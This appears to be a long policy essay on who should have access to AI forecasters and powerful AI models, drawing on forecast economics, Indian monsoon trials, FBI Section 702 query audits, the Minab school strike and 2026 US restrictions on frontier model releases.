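A forecast's effect also depends on whether readers think others have seen it. A depositor who is told privately that his bank has a 20% chance of failing may think the risk is tolerable. If he reads the same forecast on a front page, he also has to consider that other depositors have seen it and may withdraw their money before he does. Open access to an AI forecaster can have the same effect even if nobody publishes its forecasts, because each depositor knows that the others can ask the same question and will get roughly the same answer.

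Sharing a forecast with only part of the public may avoid some of this. Svensson cites the economists Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann, who found that more precise public information can, under certain conditions, raise welfare when not everyone receives it. But limiting the audience for a forecast about a bank means choosing which depositors can withdraw their money first, and a government would find it hard to justify that choice to those who lost theirs.

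Other forecasts become wrong because they are published. Suppose a ministry announces that onions will sell for 60 rupees a kilo. Farmers plant more onions, and the price falls to 30. If publishing a price of *P* always brings the actual price to 60 − *P*/2, the ministry can still find an accurate forecast by solving *P* = 60 − *P*/2, which gives 40. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The bank example has one too, but publishing it would be very harmful.

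Onion farmers want to grow something different from everyone else, because a crop that everybody grows is cheap, whereas depositors want to withdraw their money if others are withdrawing theirs. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) show that when people want to match each other, they react more strongly to public information and the economy becomes more volatile. Morris and Shin find the reverse when people want to differ, with each person relying too much on their own evidence. Publishing forecasts about banks, currencies and petrol shortages is therefore riskier than publishing forecasts about crops.

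A warning that prevents the outcome it predicts may be the most useful kind, but it scores badly. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of a serious measles outbreak, the town vaccinates its children and no outbreak follows, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49. A conditional forecast would be fairer and more informative, such as 70% if vaccination stays at its present level and 5% if it rises to 95%. The forecaster could likewise publish the bank's chance of failure if depositors keep their money there. But AI systems have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and depositors may not trust each other enough to act on a reassuring forecast.

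### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farming offers the best field evidence, because farmers can respond to a forecast by changing what they plant without affecting the rain. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, with about five farming households in each. They offered farmers a forecast of when the 2022 monsoon would start in some villages, insurance against a late monsoon in others, and nothing in the rest. They chose villages far enough apart to keep the forecast from spreading between them.

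In Telangana, a three-week delay in the monsoon has historically cut cotton yields by about 7 to 12%. Yet the main official forecast covered the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in the far south, which is almost no help in predicting when it will reach Telangana. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research supplied a local forecast more than a month ahead. Its method had been right to within a week in 37 of the previous 50 years, and the researchers told the farmers this.

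The researchers measured when farmers expected the monsoon by giving each of them ten beans to distribute across a calendar of roughly two-week periods. Some farmers expected the rain as much as four weeks earlier than others. After the forecast, expectations in villages that received it were 26% closer to the monsoon's actual arrival date than those in villages that did not.

The public forecast was for an average season, and farmers' responses depended on what they had expected. For those who had expected late rain, the forecast was good news, and they farmed more land, planted more cash crops and raised their investment by 0.31 standard deviations. For those who had expected early rain, it was bad news, and they seem to have invested a little less, though this could be chance. Those who had already expected an average season changed nothing.

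Farmers who received the forecast spent 7% more per person on food. They were better off by 0.06 standard deviations on an index that also includes savings and assets, slightly more than half the effect that other researchers found for a large irrigation scheme. Both results only just pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the true benefit could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The effects on farm profits are also hard to interpret, because floods hit many villages in July. Among farmers who escaped the floods, profits changed in the directions expected from the forecast.

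The trial fits Hirshleifer's planting case very well. It does not show what happens when everyone hears the forecast, because millions of households planting more cotton would affect its price, while five households in a village would not.

The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* reports that in 2025 the Indian government sent 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the start of the rainy season, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts went by text message to farmers in 13 states, according to Sakshi Post's *AI-based weather forecasting*. The monsoon arrived early that year and then stalled for 20 days, a pause the forecasts correctly identified. A farmer who had sown at the first rain could have lost the seed during the pause.

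*India Just Proved A Better Way to Build AgriTech Solutions* (Vota, 2026) describes how researchers tested seven AI weather models on 60 past monsoon seasons. They combined the best two, from Google and the European weather centre, with a century of Indian rainfall records. The economist Michael Kremer estimates that farmers gain more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. Kremer has a stake in the result because he helps to run a weather-forecasting initiative, and a programme that reaches everyone at once leaves no comparison group for checking his estimate. Even if the true gain is only a tenth of his estimate, the programme would be an excellent use of public money.

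Others now want to copy the programme. OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announces $60 million to bring AI forecasts of weather and crop disease to 100 million farmers over three years, or about 60 cents per farmer.

A large audience also makes a forecast's mistakes more harmful. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that India's weather agency expected the 2026 monsoon to reach Kerala by 26 May, and it arrived nine days late. When farmers rely on their own guesses, some sow too early and others too late, so part of the harvest usually survives. If 38 million farmers follow the same wrong date, they all lose their seed in the same week. Morris and Shin describe the same danger, but here it comes from farmers trusting a good forecast rather than wanting to match their neighbours. Sending probabilities instead of a single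 date would help, because a farmer who reads "60% by 15 June" has a reason to keep some seed back.

### Who gained from the El Niño forecasts in Peru

Farmers own what they plant, so a better decision benefits the person who makes it. Peru's fishing industry was different. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, drives away the anchovies the industry depends on. Forecasters saw signs of a strong El Niño before it peaked in 1997–98. Kenneth Broad, Alexander Pfaff and Michael Glantz later studied how people in the industry had used the forecasts.

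They found that the prospect of a poor season gave fishing companies a reason to lay off seasonal workers sooner. Suppose a fishmeal plant dismisses 200 people three weeks early. The company saves 600 weeks of wages, and the workers lose the same amount. The forecast has moved money from one group to the other, as in Hirshleifer's corn market, even though it was accurate and anyone could read it.

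Sharing the forecasts only with the companies would not have helped the workers, who would still have been laid off, but without warning. Public forecasts at least gave those who heard and understood them some time to look for other work. But many people had little access to the forecasts, and a worker with no savings and no other employer nearby could do little with the news. Broad and his colleagues therefore argued that anyone who claims a forecast benefits society should specify who benefits, whether companies, workers, consumers or later generations who will need the fish.

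Publishing a forecast gives everyone the same knowledge but not the same ability to act on it. In Telangana, the researchers gave the forecast directly to farmers who controlled their own land. A government that publishes an El Niño forecast could help fishing workers act on it by paying for a few weeks of lost wages or retraining, though this would cost far more than sending them a text message.

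### Two seconds and twenty-four hours

Early access falls between full publication and secrecy, with some people seeing a number shortly before everyone else. The University of Michigan surveys American households about their finances and publishes an index of consumer sentiment, which investors use to judge where the economy is heading. Thomson Reuters paid the university for the right to distribute the index. In early 2013 the public got it at 10:00, ordinary subscribers got it at 9:55, and clients who paid extra for a high-speed feed got it two seconds before the ordinary subscribers.

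The finance researchers Grace Xing Hu, Jun Pan and Jiang Wang found that trading in those two seconds was highly concentrated and that prices fully adjusted within about 200 milliseconds. Investors who traded after that paid a fair price. The losers were probably people whose offers to buy or sell were still standing when the fast traders received the number. Nobody can build a factory or plan a shop's stock in two seconds, so this foreknowledge did almost nothing except move money between traders.

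Thomson Reuters suspended the two-second release in July 2013, after New York's attorney general began investigating it. Its defenders had one good argument, that the fees helped pay for the survey. A forecasting company could similarly sell its answers to traders first and use the money to publish them for everyone later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the public has to wait, since a two-second delay does almost no harm but a month's delay would make a monsoon forecast useless.

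Under British rules from 2008, ministers and their advisers could see official statistics up to 24 hours before publication to prepare a response. Critics, including the Royal Statistical Society, argued that this gave ministers time to put their own interpretation on bad news and risked leaks. The Office for National Statistics ended the practice for its own figures on 1 July 2017, although the rules still let other departments continue.

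The economists Alexander Kurov, Alessio Sancetta and Marketa Halova Wolfe compared markets before and after the change. While officials had early access, prices tended to drift in the right direction shortly before the figures came out, and this drift disappeared once early access ended. The pattern is hard to explain unless someone was trading on the numbers before their release, though it does not prove that any particular official leaked them.

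Britain lost little when it stopped giving ministers inflation figures before publication, because a minister who learns last month's inflation a day early can only prepare a statement. A port authority that learns of a likely outbreak a day early can open quarantine beds, and a central bank that sees a bank in trouble can arrange an emergency loan before depositors hear of it. Such a head start can protect the public, and it should last about as long as the preparations take. Central banks that withhold some of their own forecasts for years need a different justification, because preparations don't take that long.

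## Whether restricted users can be held to account

A health ministry with sole access to a powerful forecaster might use it to open quarantine beds a day early. One of its officials might also use it to tip off a friend who trades shares. The case for reserving the system depends on somebody discovering and punishing that misuse. Reserved AI forecasters are too new to show whether this would happen, but the FBI's searches of intercepted messages are a close comparison. Only trained staff may make these searches, for specified purposes, and lawyers, auditors, a court and Congress all check them. The searches return stored messages instead of predictions, but in both cases outsiders have to find out what a restricted user asked and be able to do something about it.

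### How the FBI searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Some of those targets write to Americans, so the agencies also hold Americans' messages. The FBI receives the messages of about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its own national security investigations.

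An agent can search this material for an American by name, phone number or email address. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), the agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search so that it brings up little else. For example, an agent who learns that a foreign government's hackers have written to an engineer at a water company may search for the engineer's email address, but she may not do so for a personal reason, such as checking him as a prospective tenant.

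Since April 2024 the agent has also needed approval before searching, which at the FBI must come from a lawyer. The system records the search term, the date, her identity and her written reasons. The FBI's deputy director must also approve any search for a politician, a candidate or a journalist. The Justice Department's National Security Division, which is independent of the FBI, then reviews every search that the FBI has labelled as concerning an American. The division reports violations to Congress and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the search rules each year.

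On paper, these arrangements meet Bovens's definition of accountability very well. The FBI adopted most of them only after years of violations.

### What the surveillance court found

Reviewers found few problems in the first years but many from about 2016, often because agents had run "batch jobs", which search for a long list of names with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

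In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's rules, as its staff applied them, violated both the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The FBI did not make agents write down why they were searching for an American, although the CIA and the National Security Agency did. Outside lawyers the court had appointed as advisers proposed that agents write down their reasons before seeing the results.

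In 2019 the FBI began asking agents to explain their searches, but it let them choose a reason from a menu. The court later doubted that a menu choice counted as a statement of facts. Reviewers found improper searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, for suspects in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and for members of Congress. One batch of searches covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent".

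An official with access to a forecasting system could run a similar batch of questions, asking how likely each of the 19,000 donors is to fund the opposition next year. The FBI case suggests that outside reviewers would eventually discover this, provided that the system had recorded the questions. But the worst problems in that case continued for about five years after reviewers first noticed them, and most governments could use such a list to win an election in less time than that.

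### From three million searches to 5,518

The number of searches then fell dramatically. These are the official totals, each for the twelve months to the end of November.

| Year | Search terms linked to Americans | Main change during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | FBI creates an internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Searches exclude intercepted messages by default; lawyers approve large batches |
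| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties for repeated mistakes |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Prior approval for every search about an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI starts logging some searches it had not counted |

The steepest fall in searches, 96% in one year, followed the change to the default setting. Until the summer of 2021, agents who searched several FBI databases at once also searched the intercepted messages unless they remembered to exclude them, and many did not know they were doing so. The fall protected privacy, because an accidental search can intrude as much as a deliberate one. But much of it came from better software, so it is weak evidence that officials had become more careful.

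The 2021 peak also exaggerates the number of Americans involved. Most of that year's increase came from batches in a single investigation of foreign hackers. According to ODNI, the FBI counts a batch of one American and 49 foreigners as 50 searches about Americans. But it counts a name only once, even if agents search for it 50 times.

The share of searches that followed the rules also rose, and it is better evidence of careful behaviour. The FBI's internal auditors sampled searches from the year to March 2021 and found that 82% met the legal standard. In a sample from July 2021 to March 2022, 96% did. Justice Department lawyers then reviewed all 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as concerning Americans in the year to April 2025, and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Of the violations, 37 were typing errors, 49 were searches that lacked only the required approval, and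 just 18 were searches that the agent had too few facts to justify.

These figures are the strongest evidence for reserving a system for officials. The federal privacy board, PCLOB, also credits the approval requirements with reducing violations. A large agency that had broken its rules for years followed them much more closely once its staff had to ask for approval first and knew that someone would read every request.

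The reviewers' independence seems to have been essential. The lawyers found 127 violations, while FBI field offices reported only four others themselves in the same year. Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined a different FBI power, which is to open preliminary inquiries called assessments (GAO 2026). For assessments, the FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches, and it admits that this probably misses some.

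### Why the fall is hard to interpret

Nobody has properly analysed why FBI staff now search so much less. Officials suggested to the inspector general that staff were put off by tedious forms, by two sets of auditors asking about the same searches, and by fear of punishment. Some staff called the penalties "FISA jail", after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. None of the interviewees who made searches said they were reluctant themselves, though several had heard that colleagues were.

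Several officials worried that agents were missing threats, but the published totals can't show whether they were. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 searches would have revealed a danger, and that new rules cut the number of searches to 1,000. The published total would be the same whether agents kept all 100 useful searches or dropped 60 of them.

The Record reports that about 38% of searches returned any data in 2024 and about 28% in 2025. If those shares apply to the official totals, roughly 2,100 searches returned data in each year, so the 1,900 extra searches in 2025 seem to have produced almost no additional hits. ODNI notes that an empty result can be useful, such as by clearing someone who shares a name with a terrorist. Even so, these figures are not evidence that agents held back many productive searches in 2024.

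Users of a forecaster could become too cautious in the same way. A health official who expects an awkward interview after every question may not ask about a strange cluster of pneumonia until it is too late. Almost everyone the inspector general interviewed wanted a practice area where staff could learn without risking a violation. A practice area for a forecaster would be easy to provide, since officials could practise on past events.

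### The searches that nobody counted

A compliance rate covers only the searches that reviewers know about. The FBI's main system had a filter that let an agent open the results for a foreign target, pick someone from a list of people who had exchanged messages with the target, and read that person's messages. If the person was American, this was in effect a new search, but the system did not record it or require approval.

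Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in about August 2024. They had no access to the system and depended on watching FBI staff use it. They thought most of the filtered searches would probably have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed an earlier search, but they couldn't check without records. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year, after changing it to log each use.

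If, for example, agents had made another 9,000 filtered searches for Americans, all without approval, the true compliance rate would have been about 50%, but the published rate would still have been 98.6%.

Filters were still a problem a year later, when the court objected in a secret ruling on 17 March 2026 to filters that let analysts access Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* compiles what the press has learned about the ruling. The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but authorised another year of surveillance, and the Justice Department appealed.

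The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary of it, but had published neither by 27 October. It did publish a fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, which gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for searches that the FBI had identified as concerning Americans and the Justice Department had reviewed. According to IBTimes UK, a fact sheet with that figure came out eight days after the ruling, and none of the seven issued that month mentioned the court's findings. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the filtered searches were neither audited nor counted in the annual totals.

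The court did its job, but the public and most of Congress could not use what it had learned. Recorded searches became rare, falling to 5,518, but that count leaves out any searches that went unrecorded.

The same gap could easily occur with an AI forecaster. An official might get approval to ask whether a region will see unrest in March, then ask follow-up questions until the system names a particular union. The forecaster's sub-agents also generate their own questions while researching an answer. A log of only the first question would miss most of what the official learned.

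### What Congress did when the law expired

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that the agencies would regularly have to defend it. In April 2026 it extended the law by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026), and then by another 45. Lawmakers from both parties wanted agents to get a court's approval before searching Section 702 data for an American's information. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Congress that requiring a warrant for information the government already held would be a mistake.

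The House passed a milder bill. It would have required agents to send the Director of National Intelligence's office a written reason for every search, and made intentional misuse punishable by up to five years in prison, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). But the House had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, and the Senate refused to take the bill up. Democrats objected to the acting director at the time, so on 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, and the law lapsed the next day.

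The lapse had little practical effect. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* explains that existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. In November the new director, Jay Clayton, testified that the agencies' collection of foreign messages had not fallen substantially. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought Congress could renew the law that year only by attaching it to a larger bill.

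An expiry date gives a legislature some bargaining power, but ending a whole programme is too severe a punishment for a missing form, and members voted partly on matters unrelated to searches. A law on reserved forecasters could use a narrower, automatic penalty. For example, officials might lose the right to ask about named citizens whenever a court ruling on such questions was overdue for publication, but could still ask about foreign armies and epidemics.

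### The strike on a school in Minab

Secrecy is harder to overcome in war. Maven, an AI system from the American software company Palantir, helps the US military find and choose targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

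Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

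Different people are accountable under each of the three explanations. If the intelligence was old, the people who maintained the target list have to explain why nobody had updated it. If a commander ignored a warning, that commander has to explain why. If staff relied too heavily on the system, the people who set the pace of the attacks have to say how much time they allowed for checking. Checking 1,000 targets carefully, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift each. A large military could do that, so the speed of the campaign does not prove that nobody checked.

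Soldiers answer to their commanders, and the Pentagon answers to Congress. But by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right or whether anyone had faced consequences. No forum in the United States is required to hear questions from the families in Minab. Palantir and Anthropic can each truthfully say that they did not choose the target. The military chose it but has not publicly explained how.

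The Minab case weakens the claim that public office guarantees accountability. Outsiders have only press leaks and a company's denial to go on, whereas for Section 702 they have yearly totals, published court opinions and an inspector general's review. The case doesn't show that private users would have behaved better, and nobody proposes open access to a live targeting system.

### Whether officials use good forecasts

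Officials may ignore a forecasting system reserved for them even if they never misuse it, in which case the public goes without the system and gets little in return. US intelligence agencies have some experience of this. From 2010 they ran an internal prediction market for about a decade, in which staff with security clearances bet on world events. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found the market more accurate than the agencies' written reports. The psychologist David Mandel objected that it was too soon to call the market better, because readers had to guess what probabilities the reports' wording implied.

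The agencies never made the market a regular part of their reporting. For *Obstacles to harnessing analytic innovations in foreign policy analysis* (2022), Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security professionals to find out why. The interviewees described bureaucratic politics, decision-makers who had little interest in probabilities, and staff who did not know what the market could do. An AI forecaster would remove only some of these obstacles. It can explain its reasoning in plain words, but a department that dislikes being contradicted will dislike it just as much from an AI.

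Britain's Cabinet Office set up a similar site, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. A year later, *The Economist* reported that the site had 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries. Officials are evidently willing to make forecasts, but their participation is weak evidence that ministers act on them.

Ministers can also avoid a forecast they expect to be embarrassing. In September 2022 the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes Britain's official economic forecasts, gave the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, a draft on his first day. Later that month he announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast. The government's borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England had to step in to steady the bond market. Because the office is independent of the Treasury, it could tell members of parliament that the draft existed. If the Treasury had owned the only forecaster,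 members might never have learned of it. Parliament later passed a law to stop governments making major tax and spending announcements without an independent assessment.

### Logs, auditors and rivals

Any check on a restricted forecasting system starts with a query log. The FBI's experience suggests that the log should include officials' reasons for their queries, their follow-up questions, and the questions that the system's own agents ask. Officials should write their reasons in their own words before they see the answer, because a menu makes it easy to pick whatever reason will get the query accepted. The log should be stored where users can't edit it.

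A log shows what an official asked but not what the official did with the answer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that would help with this. The proposal is mainly for AI laboratories and organisations that use advanced AI, but it suits governments too. For each important decision, the record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. Officials could classify the record's contents but not its existence.

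Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a levee will fail, an engineer urges evacuation, and a minister decides to wait. Under this proposal, the engineer's warning and the minister's written reply would be recorded before anyone knew the outcome. If the levee failed, reviewers would ask whether waiting had been reasonable given a 30% risk. This is much fairer than judging the minister by the result, since a sensible decision will sometimes turn out badly, and it would reduce the temptation to avoid difficult cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. The agent who avoids violations by not searching is doing something similar.

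They concede that a record cannot hold anyone to account unless somebody can correct the decision or punish the person who made it. A department can also add the challenge after the decision, so that the record shows dissent that could not have changed it. Time stamps that the department cannot alter would make this harder.

Auditors need staff, independence and their own access to the system. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the bureau eliminated the position of office head and moved the office into another division. The legal requirement that the Justice Department audit every search was due to end by 20 April 2026, although the inspector general wanted the reviews to continue. The Justice Department's lawyers were outsiders to the system and learned about the filter late. Auditors of a forecasting system would have a better chance of finding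 such a gap if they could log in and try its features.

Auditors also need power over senior officials. Dan Bongino, who became the FBI's deputy director in March 2025, declined the inspector general's request to interview him about his approval of sensitive searches. The inspector general did not try to compel him, mainly because he had held the post for only a few weeks of the period under review. The law bars political appointees from approving such searches, but the FBI classed Bongino as a career official even though he had not worked his way up through the bureau. A rule that depends on how an official is classified can fail to exclude the people it was meant to exclude.

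Rival bodies with the same access, such as the opposition's staff, can add a check that auditors cannot, because they have a motive to look for problems. But giving them access also increases the number of people who might leak a dangerous answer. A sensible compromise would be to give rivals full access on most subjects and let only a few cleared representatives see answers that could help an attacker.

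These checks should cover the developer's own staff as well as officials. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else does. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center for Justice) that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Before any outside customer has access, an engineer at a forecasting company could ask the system whether a rival's drug trial will fail. If the rules apply only to customers, no auditor will see that question.

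### Publication after a delay

Staff at the US Federal Reserve prepare a detailed economic forecast before each meeting on interest rates, and the Fed publishes it about five years later. The delay lets policymakers read frank advice without alarming the markets, and outsiders can eventually see what the policymakers knew.

In *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), the economists Christina and David Romer used the published forecasts to compare the staff with the policymakers, who make their own forecasts after seeing the staff's. For inflation and unemployment, the most accurate combination of the two gave almost all the weight to the staff's forecasts. The policymakers' changes added nothing useful, but there were signs that the policymakers acted on them when setting interest rates. The results for economic growth were less clear. The public needs to know whether the people with access to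 a reserved forecaster use it well, and the economists could check this without special access.

Five years is too long for most purposes, though. A president or a Fed chair serves a four-year term, so the people responsible may have left before anyone can question them. Researchers can still learn from the record, but it comes too late for voters to use. The delay should depend on how long publication would be dangerous. A forecast of winter demand for hospital beds can be published in the spring, while one about a bank may need to wait until the bank is safe or has failed. A fixed maximum would stop officials from withholding forecasts indefinitely by claiming that the danger hasn't passed.

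Auditors could see each question as soon as a user asks it, and a legislative committee could see the full log every few months. The public could get a monthly count of questions by department and subject, including those whose answers remain secret. For example, a ranking of the weakest electrical substations should stay secret until engineers have strengthened them, but the public can safely learn within a month that somebody asked for it.

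## Who picks the permitted users: the United States in 2026

At the start of 2026, AI companies in the United States chose who could use powerful AI systems. By the summer, the federal government was making part of that choice, mostly under rules that the public could not read.

These restrictions were a response to what new models could do in hacking and biology, not to forecasting. But they are the best available example of a government deciding who may use the most capable AI, and they covered some general-purpose models, which AI forecasters also run on.

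### Companies choose their own partners

In April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software. It gave selected cybersecurity partners early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair flaws first. In the same month, OpenAI restricted access to its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, was roughly similar to Glasswing.

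The companies themselves decided whom to admit, and according to Quartz (2026) large business customers were among the most common beneficiaries. Security needs could explain this, since a large bank has many systems to protect and a security team that can use the model. But the bank is also a valuable customer, which gives the companies a commercial reason to choose it over a rural hospital.

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos also alarmed the government. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought the claim had worried everyone, though he granted it had some truth in it (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

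### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a four-step review of new models.

1. The government measures models' hacking ability with a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
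2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end with the model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer hands over a model on 1 September and partners receive it on 1 October, the public could get it in October or the following March, because the order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access.

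The order describes the arrangement as voluntary, and one clause says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* calls this a prohibition on mandatory licensing, which goes further than the text, because the clause does not affect any power the government has under other laws.

Under another clause, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court. Executive orders routinely include such a clause. A company or hospital treated unfairly in the process would therefore need another law to sue under.

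There is good reason to classify the tests. A developer that knew them exactly could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Neither risk is a reason to classify the procedure, just as a driving examiner can keep the route secret and still publish what candidates have to do, how long the test lasts and how to complain about the result.

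Officials also had good reasons to get involved. The order tells them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A company guided by revenue might overlook these users. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, adds that new capabilities require the government and industry to coordinate on national security. It also says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

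### Two interventions in June

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a power that the order had not mentioned. It issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had unveiled days earlier. An online service does not usually know its users' citizenship and cannot infer it from their location, since foreign nationals may live in the United States. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

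Quartz reports that officials were worried about the models' safety guardrails. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University who had read an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had any factual basis. He had not polled the industry, but other technology experts also criticised the decision.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Quartz later reported that roughly 100 organisations had been approved. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two. Officials may have thought that a powerful model available only to known users was less dangerous than a weaker one open to the public. That would be a sensible view, and publishing it would have let people test it against the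 evidence.

OpenAI limited access to its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same day. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI did not name the partners, who numbered about 20. According to AsiaOne, only customers the administration had approved could use the model. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials chose the partners, vetoed some of them or simply read the list.

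OpenAI complied because the process seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks, but it objected and did not want the process to become the long-term default. It argued that such restrictions keep the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the cyber defenders who need them. OpenAI sells access, so it gains from a wide release, but a hospital outside the group of 20 still lost a tool for finding its own security weaknesses.

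OpenAI's test results gave some support for a wider release. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It made the model generally available in July.

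Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress and co-author of a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding company by company, with no law, process or oversight, who got the newest models.

The June events also show why a request can work almost like an order. Suppose complying with a request delays a release by three weeks, and the company thinks refusing would carry a 20% chance of an export ban lasting 20 weeks, an expected delay of four weeks. The company will comply, even though no law requires it to and a ban would probably not follow a refusal. OpenAI had just watched the government force its main rival to withdraw two models. It did not say that this influenced its decision, but any company in its position would have had to consider it.

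### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order had required. The White House (2026) described it as a coordinated system for receiving and repairing flaws. If 50 banks use the same free software library, for example, they might all pay to scan it and find the same flaw. A clearinghouse seems plainly useful here because it can check that the flaw is real, have one team write the repair and send it to all 50.

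Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the officials declined to name the companies taking part. Gold also reported that the government's seemingly haphazard approach had led to widespread calls from the AI industry for more consistent regulation.

Three days later the broadcaster CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would go much further, requiring companies to get Washington's approval before giving partners a new model, including partners in Glasswing and Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, describes this as moving the decision from the companies to the government. A White House official denied it, telling reporters that the administration does not approve releases and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

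CNBC's sources and the official were all unnamed. National Law Review supports the official's account of the formal rules, since it describes participation as voluntary and says that Gold Eagle leaves the separate review of models unchanged. But both accounts could be partly right, because officials without formal power of approval can still make their wishes known, and a company that needs their goodwill may treat those wishes as a decision.

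If a community bank wants to check its software with a restricted model and gets no access, it cannot tell whether the company turned it down, an official objected, or nobody considered it, so it does not know whom to persuade.

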